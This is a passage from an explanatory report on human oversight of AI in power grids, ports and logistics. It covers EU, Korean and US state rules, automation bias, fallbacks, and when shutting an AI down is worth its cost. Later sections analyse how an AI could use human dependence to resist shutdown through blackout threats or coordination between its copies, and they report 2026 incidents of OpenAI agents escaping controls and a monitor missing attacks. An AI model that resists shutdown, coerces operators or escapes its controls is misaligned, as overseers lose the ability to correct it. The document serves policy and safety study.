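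Much of the AI on today's grids probably falls outside that description. A model that forecasts demand or decides when a battery sells power usually has no safety function. An AI controller is more likely to count if its failure could endanger people or property, because the Act's formal definition also covers such components. Ports, warehouses and farms aren't on the list of critical infrastructure, though separate rules for AI in products might cover a driverless carrier. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, so the boundary may become clearer.

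Article 14 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The company using the system must assign this role to someone with enough training and authority. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

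These duties were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The Act also generally exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A grid company could therefore install an AI controller in mid-2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14.

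A safe halt doesn't necessarily keep the service going. For example, an AI system that controls the voltage at a substation could stop safely by handing over to fixed rules or by disconnecting the substation, but only the first would keep supplying power.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats AI in energy and drinking-water supply as "high-impact" if it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Companies that provide such systems must arrange for people to manage and supervise them. The government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year.

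### Montana, New York and Connecticut

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly protects the right to own and use computers, but one section covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. The act is not a shutdown law, although Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under a title about "requiring shutdowns".

An earlier version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have needed a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI, and would have had to test and review it every year. Lawmakers later removed these requirements.

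The enacted law requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes a recognised standard into account. The operator can write the policy after the AI is running, and the section sets no deadline, test or penalty. The section applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the Act doesn't define. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement.

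The change may also make it harder to require a shutdown ability later. Under the Act, the state or a local government must show a compelling public interest if it restricts lawful computing in a way that infringes on fundamental rights. The earlier bill listed the ability to shut down AI and restore human control as an example of such an interest. The final Act instead mentions only having a risk management policy. Its list of examples isn't exhaustive, so an agency could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest.

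On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to describe all their uses of AI. They must also disclose their policies, which the commission will compare with accepted standards, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities will have to file twice a year and that the commission will use the results to decide what regulations it needs.

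The commission's concerns include invented output, wrong settings, cyber-attacks and "functional brittleness", which presumably means that a system works well until conditions become unusual. Another is growing dependency, according to the headline of *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). But the uses mentioned so far include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone pictures of trees near power lines. If those systems stopped, utilities would mostly have to do the work more slowly.

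The order's definition of AI could make the review's results misleading. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. That could arguably include the conventional optimisation programs that have planned power stations' output for decades. Utilities that list these programs without separating them from learned models will seem to depend on AI far more than they do. WXXI News reports that the review will look at the type of AI, which should help.

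In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to review each AI system that utilities use, how much human oversight it has and which outside vendors are involved, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that the petition cited statements by two utility companies, Avangrid and Eversource, about adopting AI. The petition doesn't oblige the utilities to do anything yet.

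### What the security agencies advise

CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven other agencies jointly published principles in December 2025 for using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies want operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If operators still choose AI, the agencies want them to list every AI component and everything that relies on it.

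The agencies also advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and to make sure every process can return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance when to switch back. For example, a water company might do so whenever an AI controller's pressure readings differ from those of an independent gauge by more than 5%. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

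Some of the advice would weaken a vendor's leverage. The agencies advise operators to ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's servers, and to keep the ability to turn off its AI features. They also warn that staff may lose their manual skills, and suggest training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the feel of a vibrating machine.

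This advice covers nearly everything that Montana's lawmakers removed, but it ends with a disclaimer that all of it is voluntary, so a utility can legally ignore it.

### Can a person do what the rules ask?

To overrule an automated system usefully, people need information that reveals the problem, enough time, the authority to act and a working alternative. The time they need is roughly:

time needed = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

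If serious harm would happen sooner than that, it makes no difference how good the stop button is.

Spain's operators met some of these conditions before the 2025 blackout, because they could switch equipment on their own authority and still had unused reactors. But Iberia's alternating-current links to its neighbours failed 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation. If an operator needs 10 seconds to notice a problem, 20 to decide and 15 to switch on a reactor, the first reactor connects after 45 seconds. A person supervising an AI controller would have had no more time than these operators did. Earlier oscillations had given some warning, but the danger wasn't yet visible in the voltage readings.

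Logistics decisions are often slower. Suppose a food wholesaler's AI recommends on Monday moving baby milk to another warehouse by Thursday. All four conditions hold because a planner has three days to phone both warehouses, can reject the recommendation, and can leave the milk where it is.

Human oversight may not work if there are too many decisions to review. If an AI makes 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, a planner has 72 seconds for each, which isn't long enough for a phone call. Reviewing only the 20 most unusual would leave 24 minutes for each, but if the AI picks those 20, the planner depends on it to flag its own mistakes. The company could instead use a fixed rule, such as reviewing every transfer worth more than $50,000, and add a few others at random.

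Authority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. If the planner has to justify rejections to a manager but not approvals, approving is easier.

### Automation bias

Even when they have enough time, people tend to trust automated advice too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning.

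In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events they had to deal with. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

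Professionals do better, but faulty systems can mislead them too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right on 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The pilots who followed a faulty altimeter in Casner and colleagues' study were also highly experienced.

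Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. That alone may not achieve much. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. Measuring it would be more useful. The wholesaler could slip 20 deliberate mistakes into the planner's queue over a month. If the planner caught 12, the company would know that its human check catches about 60% of mistakes. At that rate, if 1% of 400 daily recommendations were wrong, one or two bad ones would get through each day.

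### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. If something goes wrong, that person may also take the blame for a choice made by the agency or the software's maker.

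Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

His examples come from government decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. A grid regulator might likewise approve an unreliable controller because an operator sits in front of it with a stop button, even though the operator would have only two seconds to press it.

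One reply to Green is that people can stay in control of a machine without approving each action. Engineers can decide beforehand what an AI controller may do and have ordinary software enforce those limits, as in the Simplex architecture. Such limits are easier to set for equipment than for decisions about people, because people disagree less about a safe temperature or speed than about a fair bail decision. This reply fits Green's proposal fairly well, since engineers can test a limit before anyone relies on it.

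A regulator can also expand an AI's permissions in stages. In the earlier example, a faulty update released a million car chargers at once and made the frequency of a low-inertia grid fall by 1 Hz per second. If the AI had controlled only 100,000 chargers at first, the same fault would have made the frequency fall by 0.1 Hz per second, giving other equipment far more time to respond. The AI would be allowed to control more chargers only after it had a good record with the first group.

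A good record can mislead, though. If a controller runs for 180 days without a serious failure, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3 / 180, or 1.7% a day, which is still about six failures a year. The record is also weak evidence of how the controller would perform in a heatwave if there wasn't one in those 180 days.

When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the model is usually right. Suppose a model checks 10,000 readings a day, of which ten come from real faults. It catches nine of the ten but raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy readings, or about 100 a day. Only about one alarm in 12 is then real, and staff may start ignoring them all. This is why CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur.

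Fixed limits, staged permissions and alarms are therefore better than requiring a person to approve every fast action, but their effectiveness is limited by how well engineers understand the equipment.

### What the rules leave out

The law's biggest omission is that it doesn't require proof that the service can run without the AI. The EU AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust but doesn't require them. European laws on cybersecurity and critical services require continuity plans, but an operator could write one for floods and hacking without considering the loss of the AI model.

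Grid rules already contain a similar duty for control rooms. A mandatory NERC standard requires the main North American grid operators to have a backup for their control centre and to be able to switch to it within two hours. Every year they must test the switchover and run on the backup for at least two hours. A regulator could similarly require a utility to turn off each important AI model once a year, at a quiet time, and record how long it took to restore adequate service.

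A two-hour test would be long enough for a controller that has to hand over within seconds, but it would miss slower problems. California's grid operator could easily borrow five analysts for an afternoon to do the work of its outage-review tool, but it might struggle to spare them for a month. Tests of office work would need to last long enough that the operator couldn't hide a staff shortage by letting work pile up or using spare capacity.

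Rules applied to one company at a time can also leave a shared weakness undetected. Ten utilities might each have a convincing plan to hire the same contractors if their forecasting model failed, and all ten might rent that model from one supplier. The commission could detect this by comparing New York's inventories. It could also use the form to ask how long the utility could manage without each system and when it last tried.

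## Could humans come to depend on AI so much that it could not be switched off?

In principle they could, although today's power grids, ports and farms are a long way from that point. The off switch might still work, but shutting the AI down would do so much harm that nobody with the authority to do it would be willing to. If turning off an AI system meant weeks without food deliveries, a government might leave it on even after signs that it was dangerous. This could happen even if the AI threatened no one and had no aims of its own.

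### How the dependence could build up

Suppose a haulage company lets an AI system plan its deliveries because this costs less than employing dispatchers. Its rivals have to do the same or lose customers. Once most companies plan this way, loads and prices change every few seconds, too fast for a dispatcher to follow, so each company needs AI to keep up. Experienced dispatchers retire, nobody trains new ones, and the companies stop updating their old planning software. Ten years later, switching off the AI systems would stop most deliveries, although no company chose to make them irreplaceable.

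In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe similar pressures across the whole economy. They expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that don't. They also think people may stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. If a student expects AI to plan deliveries within five years, training as a dispatcher looks like a waste of time. The resulting shortage of dispatchers gives companies another reason to automate.

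*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that each decision to rely on AI makes it slightly harder to act without it, until going back becomes practically impossible even if people can see the danger. "Impossible" is probably too strong for physical infrastructure. The port of Auckland went back from driverless carriers to drivers, though it took about three years. A more likely problem is that going back would take longer than people could wait.

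An organisation that relies on an AI system could keep the legal right to stop it, and physical access to the machines, but have no other way to do the work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this situation but don't think it is inevitable, because fallbacks, experienced staff and rehearsed procedures all make the system easier to stop. They also note that a failure across many kinds of infrastructure could be a disaster without being permanent, so anyone who claimed that humanity could never recover would have to explain why.

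Kulveit and colleagues worry more that governments and companies will stop needing people. Governments have educated their citizens and given them rights partly because they needed workers, soldiers and taxes. States that live mainly on oil revenue have less reason to attend to their citizens' needs. If AI provided most of a government's income and staff, that government might neglect its citizens in the same way.

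In Emerson's terms, the haulage example is about people depending more on AI, while Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe institutions that depend less on people. Either could happen without the other, and the remedies differ. A tested fallback would let the haulage companies switch off their AI, but it would not help citizens whose government no longer needed their taxes.

People might notice either change and try to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because companies that profit from AI could spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion. None of this requires AI systems to plot together or seek power.

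### Why people might not use the switch

Officials at Britain's Foreign Office once asked Sourbut, who writes about AI risk, whether they could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut's answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties, any one of which could be enough to make a system hard to switch off. The system might become powerful too quickly for anyone to react, or do harm that people don't notice. It might have many points that people would need to disable, be able to defend itself, or keep spreading. Other valuable things might also depend on it, as with a bank that is too big to fail.

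Dependence can also divide people over whether to switch an AI system off. If a system keeps 10,000 shops supplied, the shopkeepers and their customers have good reason to resist its removal. Sourbut expects early resistance to come as much from emotional attachment to AI as from economic dependence. Emotional attachment seems less likely for infrastructure, since few people will become attached to a program that forecasts electricity demand.

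Managers can also depend on a system psychologically. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that people who have put their money and reputation into an AI project may be slow to admit that it needs shutting down. A utility director who fought to buy an AI controller would have to accept that the purchase was a mistake before ordering engineers to turn it off.

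Even a manager with no such attachment might wait too long, for reasons that Newman gives in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*. A shutdown would harm particular people, such as customers and shareholders, who would complain at once. Everybody would benefit, but only by avoiding an unknown chance of an unknown disaster. The manager could also nearly always justify waiting for better evidence. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. By the time the forecast was definite, it was too late to move the rocket.

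Newman's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then took him back under pressure. A reader objected that the board lost support because it had no good reason for dismissing him, and that switching off an AI would work if there were a good reason. That may be right when the danger is obvious, but early signs of danger from an AI system may be as hard to interpret as NASA's early forecasts.

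Newman would have an independent group, probably a government body, decide whether to shut the AI down. The group would have clear criteria and rehearse the shutdown. Its role would be modeled on that of the safety officer who decides whether to destroy a rocket that has gone off course.

OpenAI has tried a different remedy, making a pause the default when staff are unsure. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents escaped their controls during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI then changed its procedure. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is easier for a company testing agents than for a grid operator, who could pause an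 AI controller on an unconfirmed alarm only if something else was ready to take over.

### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

A simple rule is to switch the system off if:

probability of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > cost of shutdown

Suppose switching the system off would cost $50 billion in lost production, but would prevent any catastrophe that leaving it on might cause, and such a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.5%, the probability of catastrophe above which the government should switch the system off. If it puts the probability at 1%, the expected loss from leaving the system on is $100 billion, so it should switch it off. At 0.2%, the expected loss is $20 billion, and it should leave the system on.

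If a fallback kept most services running and cut the cost of the shutdown by 90%, to $5 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.05%. The government could then justify switching the system off at a probability of 0.2%. A fallback is therefore useful before anything goes wrong, because it lets people act on weaker evidence.

Under this rule, even a sensible shutdown would usually look like a mistake. If the probability of disaster were 0.5%, 199 out of 200 shutdowns would prove unnecessary. Each would cost $50 billion, and the public would see that cost but not the disaster the shutdown might have prevented. An official might keep their job after one such decision, but probably not after three. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as society relies more on AI, the immediate losses from restraining its development will become more obvious, even though the risks of continuing are probably greater.

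A company would accept more risk than a government before switching the system off. Suppose the system's maker would lose $10 billion by switching it off and at most $200 billion, its entire value, in a catastrophe. It would switch the system off only if the chance of catastrophe were above 5%, ten times the government's threshold, because most of the $10 trillion loss would fall on other people.

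Growing dependence can also keep raising the threshold. In the table below, the cost of a shutdown doubles every year as more businesses rely on the system. The estimated probability of a catastrophe doubles too, as the system becomes more capable.

| Year | Cost of shutdown | Threshold | Estimated probability | Expected loss if left on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% | $40 billion |
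| 2 | $100 billion | 1% | 0.8% | $80 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | 2% | 1.6% | $160 billion |
| 4 | $400 billion | 4% | 3.2% | $320 billion |

A government that applied the rule every year would never switch the system off, even after the expected loss had risen eightfold. The rule fails here because it leaves out how keeping the system on this year makes next year's choice harder. If the government had started with a fallback that cut the cost of a shutdown to $5 billion, it would have switched the system off in the first year by following the same rule.

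Nobody knows these probabilities. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

The $10 trillion is just as uncertain, and some people would say that no sum of money can represent human extinction. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't solve the problem, because the rule would then require a shutdown at any probability above zero.

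An AI could cause a catastrophe without having hostile aims. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, think ordinary malfunctions could make people lose control even if developers had learned to give AI the right aims. They recommend emergency plans that cover a wide range of situations and are easy to carry out.

### The cost of switching off too much

The disruption from a shutdown also depends on how precisely people can target the system. Stopping one AI controller at one port might disrupt very little. The software company Salesforce sells a product that can halt a single AI agent, or a single request to it, without affecting the rest of a customer's account. Shutting down a widely used model is harder. When Newman wrote, OpenAI would have had to turn off several services to stop its GPT-4 model, and Microsoft was running its own copies of the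 model.

People can also undo a shutdown by accident. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launching it because Twitter users had taught it to write offensive messages. About a week later, the company put it back online by mistake during a test.

Switching off an AI would do the most damage if it had spread to so many computers that people had to shut down everything it might be using. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considers responses to an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. One is to shut down the internet. Vermeer warns that without preparation this would do massive economic harm, because industrial controls, finance, traffic control and public safety all rely on it. Another is to damage the AI's hardware with an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space,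 which could also wreck the power grids that people would need to survive. In less extreme cases, authorities might only have to cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

Much of the harm from such a broad shutdown would occur even without dependence on AI. A port that used no learned models, for example, would still lose its internet connection. If an internet shutdown cost $2 trillion, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 0.5% to 20%, and keeping a fallback for each AI model would hardly lower it. It would help more to record where each important AI system runs and to have a way to disconnect it separately.

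### Could an AI use this dependence as leverage?

People might depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, even if the AI had no leverage over them, much as a farming town depends on rain. States and companies can already exploit other people's dependence on AI. An AI could do so itself only if it met several conditions at once.

An AI could use human dependence to avoid being switched off only if it provided something people needed and could stop providing it. A model that forecasts electricity demand has little to withhold, because operators could use another forecast. An AI controller might have more to withhold if it ran essential equipment and nothing independent of it could take over.

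An AI that refused to work would also need to stop customers, such as ports, from switching to a rival company's system. Otherwise its refusal would achieve little. Copies of the AI would have to act together, and so would competing systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, so coordination between copies is a real possibility. But those agents all belonged to OpenAI, so the incident doesn't show that models from competing companies would cooperate.

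Operators can replace the AI by cancelling its passwords, disconnecting its servers and installing an older program. To keep its leverage, the AI would have to block these steps or delay them for longer than people could go without the services it runs. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 tried to slow the recovery by destroying software that carried commands to the substations, but crews restored the power by hand within about six hours.

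Finally, people would have to believe that the AI would carry out its threat. A threat to black out the whole country is hard to believe from an AI that needs to keep running, because the blackout would soon cut off its own electricity. Data centres usually have backup generators, but few have fuel for more than several days, and people would have to deliver more.

A smaller threat, such as blacking out one city for a day while the AI's own data centres stayed on, would be more credible. The AI would also have less to lose if it expected people to switch it off anyway. An AI that could maintain itself without people would be more dangerous still. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that an AI might move important industry into space to rely less on infrastructure that people control, though today's systems can't do anything like that.

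Even a credible threat might not work for long. Suppose an AI threatens a blackout that would cost $30 billion unless people drop a plan to replace it. If they give in and then face a new demand each year that costs them $5 billion, giving in will have cost more than the blackout after six years. If they could replace the AI, they would do better to accept the blackout and do so.

### The sceptics' case

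AI has many suppliers, so customers can easily switch to another company's model if a small supplier has a problem, but this might not work if a large one does. Suppose one company's AI handles 40% of freight planning, and its rivals handle the other 60% and could take on 10% more work than they do now. If that AI were switched off, the rivals could cover another 6% of the total, leaving 34% without AI. Models trained in similar ways may also share a fault, in which case a government might have to stop several at once. Newman therefore advises against letting too much of the economy rely on a single design.

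Infrastructure operators tend to adopt AI slowly. California's grid operator tested its outage-review tool one part at a time, and Hydro-Québec has kept its older forecasts running beside its neural networks. Slow adoption gives people time to notice that they are becoming dependent, but it may only delay dependence, because operators have to keep paying for a fallback they rarely use. Hydro-Québec expects to drop its old models once it trusts the new ones.

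The best reason for scepticism is probably that people still control the physical equipment. They can disconnect data centres, and they run the power stations that AI needs. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could coerce people, since a system has little leverage if people can disconnect it. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people could become too dependent on AI, because a government that can cut power to every data centre still has to decide whether the country can manage without them.

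In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation, Axios reports. Such chips would increase physical control over AI systems and make them easier to stop, but they wouldn't make losing a system any less harmful. A port would need a fallback whether its AI was stopped because the authorisation had lapsed by mistake or because the AI had become dangerous.

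### What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use by its most capable models after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

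These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the argument from competition. Both companies had rivals and a lot of money at stake, but they still stopped work they considered unsafe, without waiting for a catastrophe.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about infrastructure. They mostly affected training and testing, so customers could apparently keep using the models they already had. No port or power company relies on a model that is still in training. Under the shutdown rule, fairly weak evidence of danger was enough to justify stopping, because stopping did little harm and mainly affected the companies themselves.

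*The Closing Window* recommends that restrictions on AI ideally let existing systems keep running, because this makes the restrictions cheaper and easier to accept. That approach can prevent a more dangerous model from being built, but it can't deal with a dangerous model that already controls equipment. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 took a model away from its customers, but it had been on sale for only three days and they could go back to older models. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses had used for years and couldn't quickly replace would be much harder.
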